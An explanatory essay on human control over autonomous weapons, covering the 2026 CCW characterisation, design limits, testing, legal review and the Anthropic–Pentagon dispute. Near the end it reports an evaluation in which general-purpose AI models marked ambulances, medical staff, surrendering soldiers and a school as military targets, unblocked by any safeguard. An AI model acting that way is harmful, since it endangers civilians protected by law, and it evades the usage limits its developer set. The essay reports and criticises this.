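# Human control over autonomous weapons from design to deployment, and when less physical control is preferable

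## Autonomous weapons and the meaning of human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. People design it, test it, decide where to send it and switch it on, but nobody has to approve each strike. Its sensors collect data from the surroundings, and its software compares the data with a target profile (the sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as marking a target, such as a radar frequency or the heat of an engine). A match triggers the attack. The person who activated the weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews noted in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

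Only this function makes a weapon autonomous, whatever its shape. The weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence. A radar receiver, a short list of frequencies and a steering mechanism are enough. But AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, which is a large part of why governments have been arguing about these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

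Almost everyone in that argument favours human control. Austria, which wants a treaty, and Russia, which does not, both endorsed it at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said that humans must always remain in control. Russia said that human control is important for obeying the law, and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. The two governments evidently want different things even though they use the same words, so it helps to begin with actual weapons.

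### Three weapons

The crew of an ordinary remotely piloted drone sits at a ground station and watches video that arrives over a control link, the communication channel between operator and weapon. The crew finds a vehicle, decides to attack it and releases a missile. The drone may hold its altitude and fly between waypoints automatically, but it is not an autonomous weapon because people identify the target, select it and fire. The crew has physical control, meaning that an operator can steer, fire, redirect or stop the weapon directly while it operates.

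Phalanx is a gun that navies mount on ships to shoot down incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the radar picks up a fast object heading for the ship, the computer checks its speed and course against a threat profile, and the gun fires. An operator watches and can order it to stop. The crew may have only seconds between detection and impact, which is too short for a person to aim and leaves little time to think. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the UN talks, gives Phalanx as a case where less human involvement may be more appropriate, because the machine hits incoming projectiles with much greater speed and accuracy than a human gunner could.

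The Israeli Harpy goes further. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its receiver picks up a radar signal that matches its target profile, and then it dives on the source. The crew knows the area and the kind of radar, but not which radar the Harpy will hit or when, because that depends on who switches on a transmitter. The American HARM missile also homes on radar signals, but aircrews usually fire it at a radar that they have detected or expect to find, and it flies for minutes at most. Much of the difference between the two weapons is how long and how widely they search after launch.

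### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually classify such cases by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target and attacking it. Human Rights Watch used this scheme in an early report, *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human in the loop, such as the drone crew, the weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, such as the Phalanx operator, the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, such as the people who launched the Harpy, the weapon attacks without any human input or interaction.

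The labels are useful, but they leave out most of what matters. Someone who has ten seconds to approve a box drawn around a blurred shape is "in the loop", and so is someone who has watched a building for three days. A supervisor who could in theory override a gun is "on the loop" even if the engagement ends before he has understood the display. The labels also fit a mode of operation more than a weapon, since crews can switch many defensive systems in or out of automatic fire.

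"Out of the loop" is also misleading because the loop labels record only who is present at the moment of attack and leave out decisions that people made an hour or five years earlier. The Harpy's crew chose the place, the hour and the type of radar. If they sent it over open sea where only enemy warships carried that radar, they might have more control over what it hit than a drone crew operating over a crowded town, even though the drone crew could turn its aircraft round at any moment.

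### The characterisation of September 2026

States in the CCW long disagreed about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Their Group of Governmental Experts, which has handled the subject since 2017, settled on a working characterisation when it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. (Some accounts give the 5th, because the session ran past midnight after the chair had "stopped the clock".) UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Under paragraph 25, such a system is, in substance, one or more weapons, together with the technology joined to them, that can perform three tasks (identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it) without the person who operates the system stepping in. A single weapon can qualify, and so can several acting together, as the Greek outlet InfoCom stressed in *ΟΗΕ* (2026). A radar on one vehicle that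 passes targets to a launcher on another can therefore be part of such a system, even if neither could do all three tasks alone.

The drafts differed in ways that mattered. A version from 2025, which the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will quoted in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, covered systems that "can select and engage a target, without intervention by a human user". By December the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) had "identify, select, and engage". Adding "identify" means that a weapon must also perform that task by itself to be covered, so a state could argue that a weapon is excluded if a person identifies the target and the machine does the rest. A later chair's text, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) reproduced, also replaced the "user" with "a human operating the system".

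Hours before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read into the record how the group understood paragraph 25. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, so neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function makes a difference. States had proposed wording based on those criteria, which the group considered but did not adopt. Such wording would have let a government exclude a gun from the category by declaring that it was built for defence or that its automatic mode was only a reserve. On the chair's reading, Phalanx falls within the category whether or not a human supervises it. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself seems to fall within it too, even if its crew normally flies it by hand.

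The chair, In den Bosch, also explained the exception in paragraph 25 for weapons that people send against a "specific group of targets". The phrase means a grouping that the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation that they have identified. A broader reading could exempt almost any weapon, since "all enemy radars in this province" is also a group of some kind. The exception does not apply if people name only a category and the system works out which objects in it to attack. On this reading, the exception would probably cover a HARM fired at a radar that the crew has located, but it would not cover a Harpy looking for any radar of a certain type.

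The characterisation marks out a subject for discussion and does not make any weapon unlawful. The text is non-binding, and in November 2026 a review conference gave the experts two more years to turn it into an instrument whose legal force is still undecided. The chair gave the explanation only orally, so a government that dislikes it can later say that it agreed only to the written text. The explanation is still useful because it establishes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it can do, and that how well people control it is a separate question.

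### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The best-known answer to that further question is "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase from the British organisation Article 36. The British government had given an assurance that weapon systems would always operate under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 replied that the government had not explained what such control would consist of, and asked it to commit to control of this kind. The words "over individual attacks" are important because someone who approves a month-long campaign by machines has hardly made a decision about any one attack.

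The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, partly because nobody had defined it. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted the American policy on autonomy in weapons. They started with how armed forces already use weapons, many of which no one can recall after firing. Their definition has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

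Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (of Article 36) gave a fuller account in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They started from two things they expected most people to find unacceptable: a machine applying force with no human control, and a human pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue without understanding the situation. They then called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use; timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. They applied these requirements before, during and after hostilities, so they too saw control as extending beyond the moment of firing.

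The two accounts overlap heavily, but Roff and Moyes want a potential for timely intervention, which Horowitz and Scharre do not list. A Harpy that nobody can recall could fully satisfy Horowitz and Scharre if it had been thoroughly tested and its crew had launched it with good information over a well-chosen area. For Roff and Moyes, the inability to intervene would count against it. Neither pair set a limit on minutes of flight or square kilometres of search, so an officer would still have to work out whether tomorrow's mission meets either standard.

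Thirteen years after Article 36's paper, the word "meaningful" has lost support. The agreed UN text refers to control and human judgement, and a side event in the experts' closing week had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### Control of a weapon and judgement over force

The United States had opposed the language of human control for years, and its 2018 working paper explains why most clearly. A Defense Department directive first issued in 2012 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement is a person's reasoned decision about whether, where, when and against what to use force, regardless of who or what carries it out. The United States insisted that this is different from control over the weapon, and that each can exist without the other.

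An operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgment, pressing a button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike. Automation, by contrast, can take over basic tasks and give the operator more time to understand the wider situation. It can even serve a person's intention better by taking physical control away entirely. For example, a system in US Air Force aircraft detects an imminent collision with the ground, takes over the flying, steers the aircraft clear as the pilot would want, and then hands control back.

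The United States therefore concluded that rules should aim to ensure that force carries out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that they avoid unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that the humans responsible did not mean to attack. It saw control over the weapon as one means to that end, and sometimes a poor one. It added that existing CCW protocols protect civilians without trying to increase "human control" as such, so an international minimum level of control would treat a means as an end.

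The example of the button-pressing operator is enough to show that the distinction is sound, but it is less clear how widely it applies. The aircraft example favours the distinction because practically no pilot ever wants to fly into a hillside, so engineers can build that intention into the software once and it will stay correct. Whether a particular lorry is a proper target, however, depends on who is in it, what is next to it and what has happened since morning. The United States itself gave the example of an attack on an authorised target that becomes unintended because the two sides agree a ceasefire after the authorisation but before the strike. The directive accordingly requires a weapon to finish its engagement within the time its commander and operator intended, or else to stop or seek further human input, and this requirement is a form of control even if it is called something else.

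Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "control". Roff and Moyes criticised unthinking button-pressing two years before the United States did, and they counted judgement as a part of control. The United States used "control" narrowly, for manual command of the weapon, when it criticised the idea of human control, but broadly when it claimed that smart weapons had increased states' control over the use of force. There is also a substantive disagreement over whether states should accept a common minimum of human involvement or each decide what is "appropriate" for each weapon and setting. The United States was still asking for flexibility on human judgement in September 2026, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

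### Who decides, and when

If judgement can come before the moment of attack, it matters who exercises it. A weapon's life cycle includes design, testing and approval, deployment, use, and later review or modification. In 2018, the chair of the UN expert group divided most of this cycle into four "touch points" between humans and machines. The United States recommended considering them together, because a research laboratory may have to solve a problem that an operator discovers.

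| Stage | Who decides | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Defence ministries, buyers, engineers | What counts as a target, which sensors look for it, whether anyone can stop the weapon after launch |
| Testing and approval | Test teams, lawyers, senior officials | Whether the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, and for which uses it may enter service |
| Deployment | Commanders and their planning staff | The mission, the area, the duration, the rules of engagement |
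| Use | Operators and their commanders | Whether to activate, whether to let the attack go on, whether to abort |
| Review or modification | Commanders, investigators, engineers | What went wrong, what to change, whether to withdraw the weapon |

Choices made during design and procurement limit the control people can exercise later. An operator cannot abort an attack if the engineers left out a receiver, and a commander cannot impose a two-hour limit on a weapon that has no clock. Procurement officers also influence control. They specify how human and machine will interact, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute observed in its note for an event on the UNODA programme. These early stages are also politically sensitive. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), late changes to the experts' report removed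 its references to design and development.

Physical control falls almost entirely in the "use" row. People can exercise judgement in every row, but they know different things. The engineer understands the sensor but has never seen the village where the weapon will be used. The operator may see the village, or a picture of it, but have only a rough idea of how the software processes the picture.

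### The rules that the judgement has to meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, sets the standard for that judgement. Its principle of distinction requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

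Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. No sensor measures either the harm or the advantage, so somebody has to weigh, for example, the advantage of destroying a fuel depot against the expected harm to the families living beside it.

The rule on precautions requires those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This rule is the hardest to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can recall.

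Military necessity permits measures needed to defeat the enemy, provided the law of war does not forbid them. An army can cite it to explain why it wants a faster weapon, but cannot use it to excuse an indiscriminate one.

These duties fall on people. The United States argued that the weapon itself is not required to assess whether a target is a military objective, because a commander can decide that beforehand. For instance, if the weapon can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, and the whole complex is a military objective, using it resembles shelling that area. The commander's decision holds only while the facts it relied on remain true. If an ambulance drives into the complex, the decision no longer covers everything inside the boundary. Either someone must notice and be able to act, or the commander must have allowed for ambulances in advance.

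An operator with physical control might save the people in that ambulance. The same operator might also misread the screen or fire out of anger, and an enemy might jam the link that carries the order to stop, or use the link to take over the weapon. Taking away that control removes some of these dangers, but it also removes the operator's chance to save those people, and it makes the outcome depend more on what people decided earlier. The question for each weapon, and for each place where an army means to use it, is therefore when taking physical control away from the operator leaves people with better control over the outcome.

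## Control through design and programming

When nobody steers a weapon after launch, its behaviour depends heavily on choices that engineers and buyers made years earlier. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water with a torpedo inside. Its designers wanted it to sink only Soviet submarines, so they gave it an upward-looking sonar, software that ignored surface ships and listened for a particular kind of sound, and a mechanism that released the torpedo when the sound matched. Once a crew had laid and activated the mine, people had no further part in the attack. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, described the mine in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

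### From sensor to attack

Designers make four choices that determine what an autonomous weapon detects and how it responds. They choose the sensor and write the target profile, which in the American weapons that Work surveyed is an entry in a library of approved targets. Those weapons do not attack anything missing from the library. Matches are rarely perfect, because the sea is noisy and lorries park under trees, so the software scores how well an object fits the profile, and the designers set a threshold for that score. Finally, they choose what the weapon may do when the score reaches the threshold (fire, track the object, ask a person) and what it does otherwise (keep searching, return, destroy itself).

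The choice of which actions a weapon may take is important but easy to overlook. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of AI and international law, illustrates this with a hypothetical case in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operators to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants.

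Trabucco objects that the public would then ask only whether the operator had control, and would forget the developers and planners. Her story supports this objection, because somebody must have built a drone that could fire without an answer from its operator. If the drone had been programmed not to strike without an answer, the same slow operator would have killed nobody.

### Setting the threshold

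Suppose a weapon searches an area containing 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, and its software scores each vehicle between 0 and 1. The figures in this example are invented, but any imperfect recognition software involves the same kind of trade-off.

| Threshold | Military vehicles attacked | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
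| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 49% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 18 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 60 | 40 | 3 | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 spares 87 civilian vehicles and lets 35 more military ones escape. Designers can reduce both errors at once only with a better sensor or better software. Otherwise they have to decide how many missed targets to accept to avoid one wrongful attack, and IHL does not specify a number. The number can reasonably differ between weapons. If a ship's gun misses an incoming missile, the ship may be lost, and few civilian objects fly at a warship at that speed, so a low threshold makes sense. The threshold can be higher for a weapon that targets lorries, because an army that misses one can usually look for it again later.

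The right threshold also depends on the place. If *d* is the share of military vehicles that the software recognises, *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it mistakes for military ones, and *m* and *c* the numbers of each kind present, then

civilian share of attacks = *fc* / (*fc* + *dm*).

At a threshold of 0.80 in the table, *d* is 80% and *f* is 2%. If a commander moves the same weapon to a district where only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, it attacks 8 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. The civilian share of vehicles attacked rises from 18% to 71%, although the software is unchanged. A designer who picks a threshold therefore makes an assumption about the traffic, and the weapon's safety depends on whether that assumption holds. A score of 0.80 also does not mean that the object has an 80% chance of being military, because that chance depends on the traffic too.

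### Limits built into the weapon

Designers can also restrict a weapon in ways that don't depend on how well it recognises things. A joint report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI (2020) grouped the possible controls into controls on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on its environment, and human supervision. *Operationalising human control*, by ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina in Grounded Curiosity, summarises them. Controls on the parameters of use include limits on target type, area, duration and effects, as well as deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms.

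The oldest of these limits is to restrict a weapon to targets with a recognisable signature. Buses and houses do not emit the signals of an air-defence radar, so a weapon that homes only on those signals will not target them. But the enemy can switch the radar off, or park it beside a block of flats. If both armies use the same model, the weapon cannot distinguish one side's radars from the other's by signature. And because the signature identifies only equipment, it cannot show that the crew is trying to surrender.

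Even CAPTOR's safety depended only partly on its signature. Work on the mine judged the risk of an unintended engagement extremely low for three reasons: there were no civilian objects underwater where it operated, its software ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. Only the software was part of the mine, so the designers were also relying on its surroundings and on what friendly crews knew.

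Geographic boundaries keep a weapon inside the area that a commander has assessed. They fail if the weapon miscalculates its position, and they cannot stop civilians from entering the area. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) shows how much a design can depend on a boundary. American engineers developed this small flying weapon after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers that hid after firing. LOCAAS, which passed its tests, could fly up to 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles (160 square kilometres), and destroy anything there that matched its target library.

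The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS. According to Work, its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the area grew or the mission lengthened. He added that a data link could have solved the problem, but at extra cost and with new vulnerabilities. The weapon's built-in limits were evidently not enough by themselves, and a link would have given some physical control back to an operator.

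Time limits matter partly because they also limit the area that a weapon might search. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship that moves at speed *v* for time *t* can be anywhere in a circle of area π*v*²*t*². At 30 knots, that is about 314 square nautical miles after 20 minutes and four times as much after 40. Halving the permitted time therefore cuts the area to a quarter, and with it the number of other ships that the missile might find. Even a short time limit can't guarantee that conditions will stay the same until it expires, because a ferry could cross the area in the first minute.

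Limiting the number of attacks a weapon can make stops it from repeating a mistake indefinitely. A missile can attack only once, but a gun with a full magazine can attack many times. Work described the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which uses its own sensors to pick out an armoured vehicle. He argued that human approval of every hit would take 40 operators, each with only seconds to act. The design limits the bomb to 40 hits, but that won't help if the bomb falls on the wrong convoy. Engineers also have to decide whether a limit applies to each weapon or to the whole group, because 500 drones allowed one attack each can make 500 attacks.

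Self-deactivation prevents a weapon from killing people after it is no longer needed. The CCW's amended mine protocol of 1996 sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in a thousand of all the mines still works after 120 days. An army that scattered 10,000 mines meeting this standard could still leave ten live mines, plus the explosive in those whose electronics had stopped working.

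All these limits depend on barring the system from changing its own mission parameters. If the software may extend its deadline or enlarge its search box whenever it has found nothing, the limits no longer constrain it. The bar is simple to state for a number such as a time or a coordinate. It is weaker for a target category such as "tank", because new data can change which objects the software classes as tanks even if the word on the target list stays the same.

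Engineers must also decide what a weapon does when ordered to stop. A gun on the ground can stop firing, but a missile in flight has to come down somewhere. Engineers must decide separately what the weapon does if it loses its control link, which an enemy may have cut on purpose.

### Fixed rules and learned recognition

When a weapon uses fixed rules, an engineer writes down what identifies a target. Other people can read and debate the rules, and can usually work out afterwards why the weapon fired. Fixed rules work well for recognising radar frequencies but badly for recognising something like a half-hidden rocket launcher at dusk, because nobody can list all the ways it might look.

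In machine learning, engineers collect many labelled images instead of writing a description of the target, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its outputs agree with the labels. The software can then recognise variations that no engineer thought of. Defina was much more wary of this kind of AI than Work, who expected it to reduce misidentification and therefore unintended attacks. She wrote that learned systems depend on the quantity and quality of their data, and that users often can't find out how the software got from input to output.

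If most tanks in the training images stood on sand and most lorries on tarmac, the software may have learned partly to recognise sand. It will do well on more images from the same collection but badly in a snowy town. A higher threshold won't necessarily help, because trained software can give a high score to something unlike anything in its training. Defina noted that it also makes mistakes no person would make, and that an enemy can alter objects to cause such mistakes.

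In November 2026, the American evaluation firm Vals AI tested general-purpose AI models by showing them battlefield scenes and asking them to mark military targets. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 wrongly marked ambulances and medical staff, and several models marked surrendering soldiers. Vals AI also used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did.

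These models are not weapon software, the drone scenes were computer-generated, and a specialised system might do better. But models from reputable developers gave very different results on the same photographs, so a buyer's choice of model may determine whether the weapon treats a school as a target.

Car engineers handle unfamiliar conditions by defining an "operational design domain", the set of roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car is meant to function. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposed widening the idea to include moral limits, so that designers state where a system ought to operate as well as where it can. The paper discussed cars and hiring software, but the proposal also applies to weapons. A car outside its domain can hand control back to the driver, whereas a weapon without a communications link to an operator has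 to recognise that it is outside its domain and stop. It may fail to do so if it relies on learned software that gives unfamiliar objects confident scores.

Engineers then have to decide whether the software keeps learning after deployment. If it does, the software in use will differ from the version officials approved. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) pointed out in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that nobody can exhaustively test a system that takes in new data and changes its behaviour in real time.

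Freezing the software avoids this, but an enemy who learns what it looks for can repaint vehicles or build decoys. A middle course is to collect data in the field, retrain the software at base, and approve the new version before anyone uses it. This takes days or weeks, but people can examine what has changed. It seems to offer most of the benefit of adapting, and the case for targeting software that changes during a mission looks weak by comparison.

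### Designers' decisions as human judgement

Trabucco examines the consequences for human control at each stage of the life cycle in a three-part series in *International Law Studies*. The first article covers designers. In her summary of the series for Just Security, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, she singles out how designers choose a learning method, select and clean training data, and design what the operator sees.

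Each of these choices can have legal consequences. A system trained on unrepresentative data may repeatedly misidentify the same kind of object, which undermines distinction. A poor display may overload its operator or push them towards one answer. In her Modern War Institute essay, Trabucco gave the example of a screen that reports a 95% probability that the target is an enemy. An operator might react differently if the screen stressed the 5% probability that it is not, though the information is the same. She therefore wants lawyers involved from the beginning, because engineers otherwise settle questions of IHL, perhaps without noticing.

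Firlej and Taeihagh call this kind of influence "control by design" and contrast it with "finger on the button" control, an operator's power to intervene during an engagement. They doubt that this power amounts to human control when the operator has very little time to use it. Control by design depends on trust, meaning justified confidence that the weapon is reliable and predictable.

They also found a weakness in the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. For "urgent military operational need", which the directive didn't define, a deputy secretary could waive the testing requirements and the requirement that a weapon stop or seek human input when it can't finish an engagement in time. Only the legal review could not be waived, so a government could drop most of the design safeguards when it most wanted the weapon.

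The ICRC sees a limit to this approach. Defina argued that IHL requires judgements about a particular attack, and that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. Her argument is strong for facts that change from day to day, such as who lives next to a radar. Trabucco likewise wrote that she was not suggesting that the stages together amount to meaningful human control.

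### Suppliers' restrictions on use

Armed forces increasingly buy software that others designed, and the seller may attach conditions. In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives background on the dispute with Anthropic that followed.

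Anthropic gives its account in a court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The department had used the company's model, Claude, since March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. In September 2025, the department insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

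Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power" them. He added that the weapons would need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, and that the department had not accepted.

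Officials' responses mainly addressed who decides. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that the military needs full access to any model inside its sensitive systems. He said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the point in more practical terms on CNBC on 20 November, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduced. He said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers. The restrictions he described are much wider than the two Anthropic says it kept. The sides may be referring to different documents, since the company's general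 usage policy does forbid weapons design.

By then the dispute had produced two conflicting judgments. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the designation was retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's supporting record "slim".

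On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another statute, finding that the secretary had stayed within his authority (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

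OpenAI's national security principles of July 2026 similarly state that its defence contracts do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department evidently accepts some terms of this kind, unless OpenAI's wording is less restrictive than Anthropic's.

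A supplier's restriction can work well because the supplier often knows a model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and can keep the model out of a weapon before anyone builds one. But the restriction covers only that supplier's product, and the buyer can use another supplier. A contract also doesn't change how a model behaves. No automated filter blocked the Vals AI researchers' requests to mark targets, even though Anthropic had announced rules in October against building targeting software with Claude. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards.

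The government reasonably worries about depending on a seller who can decide what an army may do with its own equipment. But manufacturers ordinarily say when a part isn't rated for a certain load, and Amodei's argument about reliability is the same kind of claim. It would be more convincing if his statement specified what evidence of reliability would be enough to lift the restriction.

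## Testing, legal review and approval before use

Testing provides evidence of whether a weapon is reliable, and someone then has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. Engineers start with verification, which checks whether the weapon meets its written specification. Validation checks whether a weapon built to that specification does what its users need. Suppose the specification of a small search weapon limits its search time to 20 minutes. Verification shows whether the weapon stops searching after 20 minutes. Validation may show that ten minutes would have been better, because convoys in the intended area move on sooner than the buyers assumed.

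In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to war as possible, ideally against a team that tries to fool it. Lawyers examine whether its use would be lawful. In the United States, some autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval.

| Check | What it examines | Who is responsible in the US | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the weapon meets its specification, and whether the specification suits the task | The military service that is buying it | Send it back to the engineers |
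| Operational testing | Whether troops can use it as intended against an enemy who adapts | Service test teams and, for major programmes, the director of operational test and evaluation | Reject a test plan, or report that the weapon falls short |
| Legal review | Whether the law forbids the weapon or some of its uses | Military lawyers, with the department's general counsel for weapons that need senior approval | Object, or approve only certain uses |
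| Senior review | Whether the design, tests, training and legal review are adequate | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Refuse development or fielding |

### Legal review

Most states' duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers check for specific bans, such as the one on blinding lasers. They also consider whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects.

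Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", so a lawyer can approve a weapon conditionally, for example for use over open sea but not over towns. The treaty leaves the procedure to each state, which reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews.

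Lawyers who review an autonomous weapon depend heavily on its testers. They can judge a rifle largely from its design and ammunition, since a soldier will aim it. To judge whether troops can direct a weapon that searches for its own targets at military objectives, they need to know how often its software mistakes a bus for a launcher, and in what surroundings. A lawyer given only an average error rate from one test range has too little information to say whether the weapon is lawful in a city. Even with excellent data, a lawyer can't settle whether a future strike will be proportionate, because nobody yet knows who will be near the target.

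### Directive 3000.09

The 2018 US working paper relied on the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons. A new edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the core of the policy did not change. The text did grow, from 15 pages to 24 by Breaking Defense's count, and it now includes a flow chart of the approval process.

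Officials first have to decide whether a weapon needs senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, do not need it. The directive also exempts several kinds of weapon that an operator supervises and can stop, if they attack objects and not people. These include weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations. Phalanx would therefore normally be exempt, but an American equivalent of the Harpy would need approval. The directive does not cover mines, so CAPTOR would probably not have needed review.

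**Before formal development**, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve the weapon on the basis of its design and plans. They verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over force, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its users intend, and that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. They also check the protection against tampering and cyberattack, the testing plans, and a preliminary legal review. Formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can do a good deal of work before they need this approval.

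Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering among the reviewing officials, who look for demonstrated results. The weapon must have worked in realistic conditions, including against what the directive calls "adaptive adversaries", who take realistic countermeasures. A test against lorries parked in the open with their engines running would not be enough. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers must have finished their review, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

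The services must certify that operators are trained in what the weapon can do and the tactics for using it. Operators and commanders must also understand its limitations under realistic conditions. The display must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system does, give feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are sensible but general. For instance, the directive sets no minimum time for an operator to decide and no maximum number of weapons for one person to watch.

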